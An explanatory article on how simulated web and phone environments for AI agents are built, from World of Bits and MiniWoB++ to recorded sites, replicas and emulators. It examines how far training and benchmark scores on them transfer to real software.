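# Simulated web and phone interfaces for AI agents: how World of Bits, WebShop, AndroidEnv and their successors are built, and how well their results transfer to real software

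## What a simulated interface is and what transfer means

A simulated interface is a web page, website, app or phone that researchers have built or frozen for experiments, so that they can reset it to the same starting point and automatically score what happens on it. Its users are AI agents, which are programs that take a written instruction and carry it out by clicking, typing or tapping. They now usually have a large language model at their core. Researchers train and test agents on these interfaces, but they want to learn about the shops, airlines and phones that people actually use, so a simulation is only worth building if something carries over to real software. This is usually called transfer, and it can mean either that simulated training improves real performance or that simulated scores match real ones. A platform can be good for one kind of transfer and poor for the other.

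### One task, step by step

Suppose an agent is told to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago on 14 March. It first receives an observation, such as a screenshot of an empty search form. It then picks an action, such as clicking on the departure field. The site reacts, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the job finished or reaches the step limit. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), puts the usual length of an attempt at 50 to 200 steps. Some experiments stop much sooner. Most of those in *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a collection of 153 copied websites, allowed 30 steps.

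The agent observes only part of the site's state. The rest includes the seats left on each plane and the prices in the airline's database. Hu and colleagues therefore treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent never sees the true state directly and chooses each action based on its observations and actions so far.

Researchers call one attempt at a task an episode. Before each episode, a reset returns the interface to a known state. On a flight-booking site, for example, the same flights are on sale again and the last booking is gone. Afterwards a verifier, which is either a program or a second model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. If researchers run the site themselves, the verifier can check the database. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of websites on the researchers' own servers, the verifier for a purchase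 checks whether the order exists, however the agent placed it. Researchers can't query the database of a live site such as an airline's, so a person or a language model usually has to judge success from screenshots and the agent's final message.

The verdict becomes the reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that picks the wrong airport at step 4 of a 40-step episode receives a 0 only at the end, and the reward doesn't identify which action was wrong. Most papers report the success rate, which is the share of episodes that succeed. To create many episodes with little effort, benchmark designers write task templates with blanks for details such as a city or a date. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates.

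### Observations and actions

A screenshot is a grid of pixels, close to what a person would see. The browser also holds the page as a tree, the Document Object Model (DOM), with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. From the DOM it derives an accessibility tree for screen readers and similar aids. According to Mozilla's documentation page *Accessibility tree*, each entry has a name, a description, a role and a state. The search button on the flight form, which might sit under a dozen nested layout elements in the DOM, appears in the accessibility tree as a button named "Search flights". Zhou and colleagues offer all three forms. The accessibility tree keeps most of the page's structure in less space, which helps a language model with a limited input length. Screenshots are harder to interpret, but they can be taken of any software, and they capture content such as a seat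 map that a site draws as a single picture.

The action space is the set of actions open to the agent at each step. WebArena's imitates a keyboard and mouse, so the agent can click, hover, type, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address. To click, the agent gives either screen coordinates or a number that the environment attaches to each element, which lets it pick the element from a list. Phone actions can be more basic. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) gives agents a screen position and a choice of touch, lift or repeat, so even a tap takes a touch followed by a lift. A dedicated action space is a short list of actions for one environment only. WebShop, a mock shop from 2022, has "search" and "choose". An agent learns a short list sooner, but no real shop accepts "choose" as input, so somebody has to write code to translate its actions before the agent can operate anything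 else.

### Learning by copying and by trial

Imitation learning, or behavioural cloning, trains an agent to copy recorded demonstrations. For example, people book flights, and the agent learns to predict their next action from the observation they had at the time. This is safe because the agent takes no actions while it trains. But once the trained agent makes a mistake, it can land on a page that no demonstrator visited, where it has nothing to copy. According to Hu and colleagues, with an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the total error can grow with εH² instead of εH in the worst case, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the total error.

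In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task repeatedly, and the training algorithm makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Some researchers do this on live sites, but it would be reckless for the flight task, since most early attempts fail and some failed attempts would make real bookings. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of the main algorithms at present, compares several attempts at a task from the same starting state, so it needs an environment that researchers can copy or restore exactly. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) used groups of eight attempts on a simulated phone. They argue that everyday apps can't be copied or restored exactly because their state is spread across private storage, caches and the company's servers.

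The first platforms took the loop of observation, action and reward from video games. The Atari suite of 2013 put 57 console games behind one interface, so that a single agent design could attempt them all. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) extended the idea to any program. The agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back keyboard and mouse events. The release had about a thousand environments, including the Atari games, 80 small browser tasks and a flight-booking task. The flight-booking task used cached recordings so that practice runs would not flood the sites or book real seats. On some browser tasks, agents struggled to find any reward by trial and error alone, and OpenAI solved these by training agents to copy human demonstrations. Toyama and colleagues later judged Universe ahead of its time, since no agent then could play the Atari games adequately through the full interface,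 and OpenAI had to limit the actions to a fixed set of keys. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) built its platform for web tasks on top of Universe.

### From toy page to live site

The most artificial kind of interface is the toy page, a small web page with, say, a calendar and an instruction to pick 14 March. It resets instantly, many copies can run side by side, and a mistake harms nobody. But it leaves out almost everything on a real airline's site. OpenAI likened its toy pages to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which people first try out image classifiers.

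A recorded page keeps the design and text of a real site. Researchers save the traffic between a browser and the site while someone completes a task, then replay it offline, which is as safe as using a toy page. However, the replay can respond only to requests made during the recording. If nobody searched for flights on 15 March, it can't return results for that search, even if the search would have been a sensible step.

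A mock site is an invented website, such as an airline or shop, with a working search and its own database, so any query gets a response. Researchers can reset it and read its data whenever they want. But it doesn't resemble any particular site that people use, and it has only the features its builders thought of.

A replica copies one real site, including its layout, content and functions. An agent can practise logging in and paying there without risk to anyone's account, and *WebHarbor* reports that resets take about seven seconds on average. Builders can't copy all of a site as large as Amazon, so *WebHarbor* reproduces only the pages, data and functions that its tasks require, and replaces features like interactive maps with approximations or static substitutes. A replica can also look right but behave wrongly. In a pilot with 26 copied sites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such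 as buttons that did nothing.

A self-hosted application avoids that problem because it is the real software. Zhou and colleagues built their code-hosting site on the actual GitLab software, filled it with data from its public counterpart and wrote scripts to reset it. This approach is limited to software that researchers can get and install. Open-source programs exist for forums and code hosting, but airlines do not release their booking systems, so the flight task cannot be built this way. Self-hosted applications also take more resources to run and reset than a lightweight replica.

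An emulator runs an entire operating system and its apps on a virtual device. Its main drawback is speed. Toyama and colleagues could not make the Android emulator run faster than real time or wait while the agent computed its next move, so a slow decision could turn a tap into a long press. Wu and colleagues measured about 4.5 GB of memory and 78 seconds of start-up for one emulated phone, compared with 400 MB and 3 seconds for their imitation in a browser. Resetting an emulated phone also does not reset data that an app keeps on a company's servers.

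A live site is fully realistic, but researchers can't reset or duplicate it. Any charges the agent incurs and messages it sends are real, and site changes or bot defences can make a task fail whatever the agent does.

This order is rough, and other papers group the interfaces differently. *TimeWarp* (2026) separates only simulated environments from live ones, while *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses four groups and puts World of Bits in the same one as WebArena. Interfaces of the same kind can also differ in realism. In *WebForge* (2026), Yuan, Yin and colleagues argue that controlled sites lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, which makes agents seem more robust than they are. They therefore generated sites and deliberately added these nuisances.

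### Training transfer

The robotics paper *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) points out that one can ask whether tests in simulation predict reality without taking a position on training there. Training transfer is the improvement on real software that comes from practice in a simulation. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent trains on a replica of an airline's site and attempts the same flight tasks on the replica and on the live site.

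| Success rate | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Live site | 25% | 65% | 40 points |
| Gap | 5 points | 15 points | |

The agent now completes 65 of every 100 live bookings, up from 25. That gain of 40 points on real software is 80% of the 50-point gain in simulation. The gap between the two success rates still grew from 5 points to 15, because some of what the agent learned, perhaps the exact position of a button, helped only on the replica, while the rest helped in both places. Someone who had only the right-hand scores would see the 15-point gap but not the gain, and might wrongly conclude that the training had failed to carry over.

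The share retained doesn't show how large the gain was. An agent that gains 5 points in simulation and 4 on the live site also retains 80%, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in use. The replica may also not account for all of the 40 points, because almost any extra training might have helped. A control can test this by training the same starting agent on something else and testing it on the live site too. If the control reaches 35%, the replica accounts for only 30 of the 40 points. *Fara-1.5* (2026) makes this sort of comparison between a model with a little training on other material and one that also trained on copies of four websites, with both tested on the live originals.

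### Score agreement

Score agreement concerns measurement and requires no training. Suppose four finished agents attempt the same tasks on a live site and on two simulations of it, X and Y. The numbers are again invented.

| Agent | Live site | Simulation X | Simulation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 40% | 20% |

X overstates every agent's score by 20 points but ranks the agents correctly. Y gives the right average score, 42.5%, but ranks the wrong agent first. A researcher choosing between agents can therefore rely on X but not on Y. X would mislead a company that wants to know how often its agent will fail customers, because it makes failures look rarer than they are.

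Several statistics measure this. The simplest is the share of pairs in the right order, which is six of six for X and five of six for Y. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings and gives 1 for X and 0.8 for Y. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is about 0.89 for Y and 1 for X, because a constant error does not change it. Neither correlation shows that X's scores are 20 points too high.

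Robotics researchers also use the mean maximum rank violation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), an agent's violation is the largest real difference in score between it and any agent that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, and the metric is the average violation over all agents. For Y it is 5 points, because Y swaps A and B, which are 10 points apart on the live site, so those two have violations of 10 and the other two have none. If Y had instead swapped C and D, which are 20 points apart, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.8, but the mean violation would double to 10. All of these measures are unreliable with so few agents. Four agents have only 24 possible orders, so a simulation that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly.

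Simulated and real results can agree very poorly. Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models on a real robot in a laboratory and in a scanned copy of the same room. With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Much of the mismatch came from agents that had learned to slide along walls in the simulator, which the real robot could not do. Changing a few simulator settings raised the correlation to 0.844. A replica of an airline's site could have the same problem if its checkout accepted an empty passenger name that the real site would reject.

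A simulator's realistic appearance helps its results transfer somewhat, but doesn't guarantee that they will. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares how well three robot simulators ranked five control models, and finds average Spearman correlations with real-world results between 0.4 and 0.7. In the simulator with the highest correlation, disturbances such as a changed layout or an unfamiliar object also hurt the models in proportions closest to those seen in reality. Training the models briefly in that simulator before the test raised its correlation from 0.700 to 0.875, so the two kinds of transfer are not entirely independent. The paper warns, however, that too much of this training hides how well a model generalises.

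Simulations may transfer better for websites than for robots, since a copied website has no friction or camera noise to get wrong. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) argues that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller on the web, provided that the copy's functions and responses follow the original. That seems plausible, but one of its main experiments trained agents on clones of WebArena's sites and used WebArena itself as the stand-in for real services. Both the clones and WebArena are controlled sites, without the advertisements, delays and changing content that *Fara-1.5* lists among the differences between its copies and the live web.

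## World of Bits: toy pages, recorded websites and crowdsourced questions

In 2017 Shi and colleagues wanted agents to practise on websites built for people, since most reinforcement learning until then had taken place in games. They needed many varied tasks, each with a clear reward. Each task also had to stay the same from run to run, but real sites change constantly. Their platform, World of Bits, has three sets of tasks. MiniWoB consists of toy pages that the researchers wrote themselves, and FormWoB consists of flight searches on recorded airline sites. For QAWoB, crowdworkers (people paid to do small jobs online) wrote questions about real websites.

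### The browser as an environment

All the tasks run in a Chrome browser inside a container, which packages a program with everything it needs. This lets researchers start many identical copies and discard them afterwards. At each step the agent receives the pixels of the screen and the page's DOM. Every element in the DOM comes with the coordinates of its box on the screen, so an agent can find the word "Search" in the page's text and look up where to click, without recognising the letters in the image.

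The agent responds with raw mouse and keyboard events, such as moving the pointer to a position, pressing a mouse button or releasing a key. A person needs nothing more to use a website, so in principle an agent could move from a toy page to an airline's site with no code to translate its actions. But simple steps take several events. To pick a city from a drop-down list, the agent must move the pointer, press the mouse button and release it, then do all three again, and it must learn on its own that these events belong together.

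### MiniWoB: a hundred toy pages

Each of MiniWoB's 100 pages measures 160 by 210 pixels, the same size as an Atari game screen, and the pages average 112 lines of code. The instruction appears at the top, and the agent works in the area below it. The page's script usually varies the details between episodes, so an agent that had to click button ONE in one episode may have to click button TWO in the next.

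The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation, now maintains the pages. Its *Environments List* shows that they vary widely in difficulty. In the easiest tasks, the agent clicks the only button on the page or closes a dialog box. In others, it operates a date picker, forwards an email, drags numbers into order, solves an equation for x or tries to win a game of tic-tac-toe. OpenAI originally left 18 of the tasks off its website because they were meant as a hidden test set. Another five require the agent to wait for something to happen, such as a delay before it may click a second button.

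The agent receives a reward between −1 and 1 only when an episode ends. The reward for a correct answer shrinks the longer the agent takes. In an example from the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page, the agent has to click the button labelled ONE on a page with two buttons. Clicking it after 2 seconds earns about 0.8, which implies a time limit of roughly 10 seconds. Clicking the wrong button earns −1, regardless of speed.

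This timer suits a small neural network that reacts in a fraction of a second. A large language model may spend several seconds on one action, so the timer would partly measure the speed of its hardware. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward* page, most publications have used a simpler version that leaves out time and partial credit and gives 1 for success and −1 for failure. Average rewards under the two schemes aren't comparable, even on the same pages.

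Even pages this small do not always reset perfectly. The Farama Foundation marks 25 of the 128 environments in its enlarged collection as not fully deterministic. Some contain animations that follow the real clock, and some have interface components that keep their state between episodes.

### FormWoB: recorded airline sites

The flight tasks use recordings of four real airline sites. People searched for flights while a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet, recorded the traffic for later replay. The agent therefore works with the airline's own layout, form and scripts as they were on the day of the recording.

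In FormWoB, the reward is the fraction of form fields that match the demonstration. If an invented query asks for a one-way flight from Boston to Chicago on 14 March for two adults, the reward depends on how many of the fields for details such as the cities, date and number of passengers match.

| Field | Demonstration | Agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip type | One way | One way | Yes |
| From | Boston | Boston | Yes |
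| To | Chicago O'Hare | Chicago O'Hare | Yes |
| Date | 14 March | 15 March | No |
| Adults | 2 | 1 | No |

The agent gets three of five fields right and earns 0.6. Partial credit helps reinforcement learning because an agent can improve field by field before it completes a perfect form. But every field counts equally, so if the agent had got only the date wrong, it would have earned 0.8 for a search that is useless to the traveller. It would also have earned 0.8 if its only mismatch had been choosing Chicago's other airport, Midway, even though the query didn't say which one to use. The score measures how closely the agent matches one person's way of filling in the form. It covers only the search, so the agent doesn't have to compare flights or pay for one.

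### QAWoB: questions from crowdworkers

Four airline sites are a narrow test, and a researcher has to set up the scoring for each new form by hand. To get a broader set of tasks, Shi and colleagues had crowdworkers write 521 question templates with blanks. A template might ask for the cheapest restaurant of a given cuisine in a given city. Workers also demonstrated how to find the answer on the real website with mouse and keyboard, and marked where it appeared on the page. An agent is rewarded for clicking the marked answer.

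This method avoids the need to judge free-text answers, which no program could do reliably in 2017. A program only has to check whether a click lands on the marked element. The method also scales well, because whoever invents a task also supplies the means of scoring it. WebArena, six years later, had fewer than half as many templates.

The simple check limits what a worker can ask. The answer has to be visible somewhere on a page, so a question such as "How much do these two items cost together?" is possible only if the site displays the total. If the restaurant's name appears in both a list and a map, an agent that clicks on the unmarked copy may receive no reward even though it found the right answer. The questions only ask the agent to look something up, so they are safe to demonstrate on a real site but leave out purchases, messages and account changes.

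### Requests that nobody recorded

The recorded pages in FormWoB and QAWoB can respond only to requests made during the recording. Suppose a demonstrator typed "Bos" into the departure field and picked Boston from the suggestions. The page requested airports matching "Bos" from the airline's server, and the proxy stored the response. If an agent types "Bost" and the page requests matches again, there is no stored response. This is a cache miss, and Shi and colleagues end the episode at that point with zero reward.

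World of Bits argues that this rule makes an agent's score on the recording a lower bound on its score on the real site. When a cache miss gives the agent zero, the real site would have returned a response, and the agent might have gone on to earn a reward. It could not have earned less than zero, because rewards in these tasks are never negative.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proved a general version of this argument, with no reference to websites. Their agent learns from a fixed set of past experience and can't try anything new in the real environment. The method builds a model of the environment from that experience and sorts every combination of situation and action into "known", where the model is guaranteed to be accurate to within a set margin, and "unknown". An unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which carries a heavy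 penalty. A cache miss has the same effect. With the penalty set at the worst possible reward, they prove that for any agent:

J(model) ≤ J(real) + [2R / (1 − γ)] × D + [2γR / (1 − γ)²] × α

J is the agent's expected total reward, R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. D measures how much the starting situations differ between the model and reality. α, the margin of error, is the most that the model's responses may differ from the real ones in known situations. D and α both run from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

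If a recording starts from the same page as the real site and returns exactly what the site would have returned, D and α are zero, so the last two terms vanish and Shi and colleagues are right. Otherwise the score on the recording can be too high. With γ at 0.99, a common choice for long tasks, the last term is 19,800 × R × α, so the guarantee is useful only if α is tiny. That is the worst case, but the error can also be large under milder assumptions. If each step of a 50-step task has a 1% chance of running into a problem that ruins the attempt on the live site but is missing from the recording, about 40% of attempts will run into at least one.

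Replayed pages behave differently from live ones. In *Web Execution Bundles*, Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic from visits to about 10,000 of the most popular websites in two standard archive formats, then replayed it. On 8,150 sites, they counted how often scripts called certain browser functions that control page styling and pass messages. Only 54% of the replay counts matched those from the original visit, and about two-fifths were too low. One advertisement that loaded on the live page appeared only as a static logo in the replay. Sites with Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to make fewer calls when replayed, probably because the protection needs to exchange data with Cloudflare's servers in real time.

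These counts overstate the problem for agents, since a missing advertisement will rarely stop anyone from booking a flight. Bot protection is more serious, because an agent could fill in a recorded form perfectly and score 1, but be blocked by the live site before it reached the form. The recorded score would then be too high to be a lower bound. So the lower-bound argument holds only for the airline's site as it was during the recording, and only if the site treats the agent like the human demonstrator.

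A valid lower bound can still be too loose to be useful. The other half of the theorem by Kidambi and colleagues limits how far the model can understate an agent's real performance, but this limit is loosest for agents that soon do something the model doesn't know. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agent A completes 60% of searches on the live site but often finds its own route. Two-thirds of its successful attempts would end in cache misses on the recording, so it scores 20% there. Agent B completes 40% on the live site but follows the demonstrators closely and scores 35% on the recording. Both recorded scores are valid lower bounds on the live ones, but a researcher who relied on them would pick B, the worse agent.

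Under this rule, the agent also learns to stay where the demonstrators went. On a real site it can easily open the wrong page and go back, but on the recording that detour ends the episode unless a demonstrator happened to take it too. *MOReL* uses its penalty to keep the agent in familiar states, where it can't exploit errors in the model. For a web agent, however, this restriction removes one of the main benefits of reinforcement learning over imitation, the chance to practise getting back from a page that no demonstrator visited. The agent can still practise corrections that need no new response from the server, such as unticking a box or closing a calendar.

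The Farama Foundation has made the penalty harsher in its versions of the Alaska Airlines and American Airlines tasks. An agent scores −1 if it leaves the page or misses a required field, so clicking one wrong link scores lower than submitting a complete form with every value wrong.

Cache misses can occur even when the agent does exactly what the demonstrator did, because many requests contain a timestamp or a session token (a code that identifies one visit) that changes every time. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, automates the repair. It records an agent's browsing session, plays it back and collects the requests that find no match. It compares each of these with similar requests in the recording to see which parts changed, then generates rules for that site that ignore those parts. The rules must not ignore differences that affect the correct response.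 For example, a rule that ignored the travel date would return flights for 14 March to an agent that had searched for 15 March.

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles unrecorded requests differently. The agent gets an error page, and the episode can continue. The tasks are short, at 1 to 20 actions, and typically involve a single part of a page, such as a date picker or a slider. Recordings suit these tasks because much of the work happens in scripts that the browser has already loaded. Missing pages are a harder problem for longer tasks that move through a site. *TimeWarp* rejects the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for evaluating agents because any page outside the archive produces an error. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) names World of Bits among the systems whose range of interaction depends on what somebody captured. It uses captured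 pages and interactions as evidence for building a working copy of the site, and goes back to the original when it needs more.

### Training and results

Shi and colleagues collected 17 hours of demonstrations on MiniWoB, or about ten minutes per page. They trained a neural network to copy these demonstrations and then improved it with reinforcement learning.

As with the Atari games in Universe, learning was feasible only with a much shorter list of mouse and keyboard actions than the platform accepted. The agent chose where to click from a grid of 20 by 20 cells, which reduced 33,600 possible pixels to 400 positions. It could press only a set of safe key combinations, so it couldn't accidentally use a shortcut that closes the page. To enter text, it pointed to a place in the query and copied from there. It could therefore enter "Boston" if the query contained that word, but not an airport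 code that the query didn't mention or the answer to a sum it had to work out.

The MiniWoB results are averages over the tasks, with human success counted as 100%.

| Agent | Success relative to people |
|---|---|
| Random play | 20.8% |
| After imitation learning | 24.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 34.8% |

Random play did so well because many of the pages are easy. On a page with one button, almost any agent that keeps clicking will succeed. On a page with two, the first button it hits is the right one about half the time. The pages are also tiny, and a click on the empty background often has no effect, so the agent can try again. If a button covers 20 of the 400 grid cells, a single random click hits it 5% of the time, but 20 random clicks hit it at least once 64% of the time. The success rate also doesn't reflect the penalty for wrong guesses. An agent that immediately guesses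 between two buttons succeeds 50% of the time, but its average reward is about zero because a wrong click loses as much reward as a right one gains.

The trained agent's 34.8% is therefore less impressive than it looks, since random play scored 20.8%. Imitating seventeen hours of demonstrations added only 4 points, about 5% of the gap between random play and human performance, although it also gave reinforcement learning a better place to start. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of the gap closed to about 18%.

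Performance dropped sharply on tasks that required the keyboard. An agent typing letters at random would produce a particular five-letter word about once in 12 million attempts, so reinforcement learning would almost never have a success to reinforce. Limited demonstrations and the awkward way of entering text probably made this worse.

Filling in a flight form requires many correct actions in a row, and random play earned no reward on the airline sites. Shi and colleagues simplified the problem by covering the parts of the page outside the form and training a separate agent for each airline. They then applied reinforcement learning to one query at a time. The agents did better than random play and occasionally matched people on a single query, but on average they were far behind people. The successes are also less informative because an agent that practises a single query can memorise the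 clicks for that trip without learning how to use the form.

These agents had no general knowledge of language or websites. Later researchers got much better results on the same toy pages, and OpenAI returned to the original goal with ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a browser for its users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the team codenamed the computer-use part "World of Bits 2". Issa Fulford, one of its developers, said reinforcement learning is worth applying only once a model can complete tasks at a basic level. The new agent got that ability from pretraining on a huge body of data. Another developer, Casey Chu, guessed that the training used about 100,000 times as much computing power as in 2017.

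### Recorded scores and live sites

The airline results come entirely from recorded responses. Shi and colleagues called the recording an "offline approximation" of the website, and they relied on the lower-bound argument instead of testing their trained agents on the live sites to see how good the approximation was. World of Bits therefore provides no measurement of training transfer or score agreement.

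Nine years later, Kar and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the missing one, with a far more capable model. They started with 146,000 websites with ready-made tasks and kept 15,600 recorded environments in which an agent had completed the task during replay. They trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model only on recorded sites and another on sites that a language model had generated. Then they tested both on live websites using three benchmarks: Online-Mind2Web, which covers many kinds of site; DeepShop, for shopping; and WebTailBench, for less common tasks.

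| Live benchmark | Before training | Recorded sites only | Generated sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |

The version trained on recordings improved by 6.7 to 11.7 points on sites that can respond to any action. This is good evidence that practice on recordings can help on the live web, even though a recording offers only a few paths through a site. But the recordings may not account for the whole gain, because the standard training procedure in *Weblica* starts by having the model copy 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model, and that alone improves its results.

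Generated sites gave better results on two of the three benchmarks, although none of them was a real website. Kar and colleagues describe recordings as a narrow and partial view of live sites, and turned to generated sites partly for tasks in which the site has to store what the agent did. A generated shop can keep any product in the cart from one page to the next. A recorded shop can do this only if the page's own scripts handle the cart or somebody added the same product during the recording.

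## MiniWoB++: what solving the toy pages did and did not show

In 2017, the best agent reached about a third of the human success rate on the World of Bits toy pages. By 2023, an agent that saw only the screen scored slightly higher than people on 59 of the tasks. The pages had changed little, and researchers had mostly changed what the agent could see and do, and how they used demonstrations.

### Harder tasks and workflow-guided exploration

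Liu, Guu and colleagues added harder tasks to the collection in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) and called them MiniWoB++. Later papers use that name for the old and new tasks together. In one original task, the agent ticks up to six named checkboxes and presses Submit. One new version names up to twelve boxes, and another uses synonyms, so the words in the instruction don't match the labels. Other new tasks shuffle a form's fields, change its layout or phrase an email request in the different ways people would.

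The usual method at the time was to copy demonstrations first and then continue with reinforcement learning. With few demonstrations, agents picked up the wrong habits. Some pressed Submit too early, probably because every demonstration included that action while the boxes to tick kept changing. Others ticked and unticked the same box forever. Liu and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to narrow the agent's search, without having it copy them. They called this workflow-guided exploration. Forwarding an email shows how it works:

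1. A person forwards Bob's message to Alice by clicking the email, clicking Forward, typing Alice's name and clicking Send.
2. A program lists many descriptions that fit each action. The first click could be "click something near the text Bob", "click something near the sender's name in the instruction" or "click any block on the page". One description per action makes a workflow.
3. In a new episode, the instruction is to forward Carol's message to Dan. A simple exploration policy picks a demonstration of the same kind of request and chooses one description for each step. It then acts at random on any element that fits.
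4. If the episode succeeds, the policy becomes more likely to choose those descriptions again. "Near the text Bob" fails when the message is from Carol, and "any block" rarely hits the right email, so the policy comes to prefer descriptions between these extremes.
5. Successful episodes go into a store. A neural network that reads the whole DOM trains on them and also practises on its own, adding its own successes to the store.

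If, hypothetically, the page offered 30 options at each of the four steps, random actions would forward the right email about once in 810,000 attempts. A good workflow might leave five emails to choose from at the first step and one option at each of the others, so one attempt in five would succeed.

The exploration policy chooses its descriptions without using the page's contents. This lets it learn quickly, but it can't adapt when the page changes. It only has to succeed often enough for the network to learn from its successes. The table gives success rates on some of the tasks, with ten demonstrations for each.

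| Task | Copying, then reinforcement learning | Exploration policy alone | Network trained with workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick up to 6 boxes | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Tick 5 to 12 boxes | 0% | 43% | 84% |
| Tick boxes named by synonyms | 51% | 34% | 94% |
| Fill in a form with changing field order | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Fill in a form with changing layout | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| Act on a given number of matching posts | 2% | 3% | 42% |
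| Act on every matching post | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On several of the hardest tasks, using workflows with ten demonstrations worked better than copying 1,000. The last row shows the method's limit. Exploration still has to reach a success by chance, which may never happen on a task that takes up to 12 correct steps.

### The Alaska Airlines form

Liu and colleagues also tried a much larger page, the flight search form from Alaska Airlines' mobile site. It has over 200 DOM elements, compared with about 10 to 50 on a toy page, and a typical search takes at least 11 actions. They estimated that a random agent had less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of earning any reward. On round trips, their agent earned an average reward of 0.97 after a single demonstration, while Shi and colleagues' agent had reached 0.57 with about 80. On a harder version that added one-way flights, passenger numbers and seat types,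 Liu and colleagues' agent earned 0.86 with ten demonstrations.

As in FormWoB, the reward is the fraction of correct fields, so 0.86 is hard to interpret. An agent that gets one of seven fields wrong on every search scores about 0.86 but would be of little use to a traveller. An agent that completes 86% of searches perfectly and scores zero on the rest has the same average and would be much more useful.

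The airline's form was real, but Liu and colleagues had moved it into the MiniWoB framework, replaced the airline's server with a JavaScript function and fixed the date at 1 March 2017. The agent had to operate the airline's date picker and airport suggestions, which is a real advance on the toy pages. The researchers took the result as evidence that their method can handle long tasks on real-world websites, but the agent never had to deal with slow responses, a redesigned form or bot protection.

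### From page elements to pixels

This agent clicked DOM elements by reference, so it chose among a few dozen elements instead of thousands of screen positions and didn't have to recognise anything visually. But it couldn't drag a box or click a particular point in a drawing. Liu and colleagues kept only the 40 of 80 public MiniWoB tasks that an agent could do by clicking elements and typing words from the instruction.

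Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, returned to the mouse and keyboard actions of World of Bits. Their agent, CC-Net, received both pixels and the DOM. They trained it by imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time, much as Shi and colleagues had proposed. Seventy-seven people recorded 2.4 million demonstrations, or about 6,300 hours, compared with 17 hours in 2017. CC-Net matched the human average across all 104 tasks. With only about six hours of demonstrations, it did not significantly outperform reinforcement learning alone, which helps explain why demonstrations had helped the 2017 agent so little.

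CC-Net depended heavily on the DOM. Removing it cut performance by 75%, while removing the pixels had a much smaller effect. Even in tasks with shapes and lines, the DOM of these toy pages describes the drawings, so the agent could find a circle without seeing it. In one task, the agent has to type distorted letters like those in a CAPTCHA, and the DOM contains the answer as plain text. A real site would be unlikely to expose the answer this way, because CAPTCHAs are meant to keep bots out.

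*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent, Pix2Act, that had no access to the DOM. It received a screenshot with the instruction drawn at the top and responded with mouse and keyboard actions. Its model had first been trained on a huge number of web pages to predict simplified HTML from partly masked screenshots. After it also learned to imitate demonstrations, it scored 66.5 out of 100, compared with 17.1 without the HTML-prediction training, so the weakness of earlier pixel agents came largely from not having learned to read a screen.

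The rest of the improvement came from tree search, which tries several possible continuations before choosing an action. Shaw and colleagues used it to collect 826,000 episodes and trained the agent on the successful ones, which raised its score to 96.2. Tree search suits a toy page because researchers can reset the page, and the page always responds to an action in the same way.

| Agent | Observation | Actions | Demonstrations | Tasks | Result |
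|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DOM | Click an element, type words from the instruction | 3 to 10 per task | 40 from MiniWoB, plus new ones | Better than the 2017 agent on all but two of the 40 |
| Humphreys and colleagues | Pixels and DOM | Mouse and keyboard | 2.4 million | 104 | Equal to the human average |
| Shaw and colleagues | Pixels | Mouse and keyboard | 1.3 million before filtering | 59 | 96.2, against 94.3 for people |

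The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other, because the groups used different tasks and scoring rules. Shaw and colleagues kept the tasks whose demonstrations their software could reproduce, regardless of how well the agent did on them. But this excluded tasks that involve scrolling, most copying and pasting, and some moving objects, including the flight-booking task and both tasks on which CC-Net scored zero. On the 59 tasks they used, CC-Net scores 96.3, which is level with their agent. Liu and colleagues turned off partial credit on the toy tasks, while Shaw and colleagues kept it.

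The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of agent. In *WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on 125 MiniWoB tasks, and it scored 66.1%. The same agent scored 82.9% on a subset of 56 tasks that an earlier paper had used.

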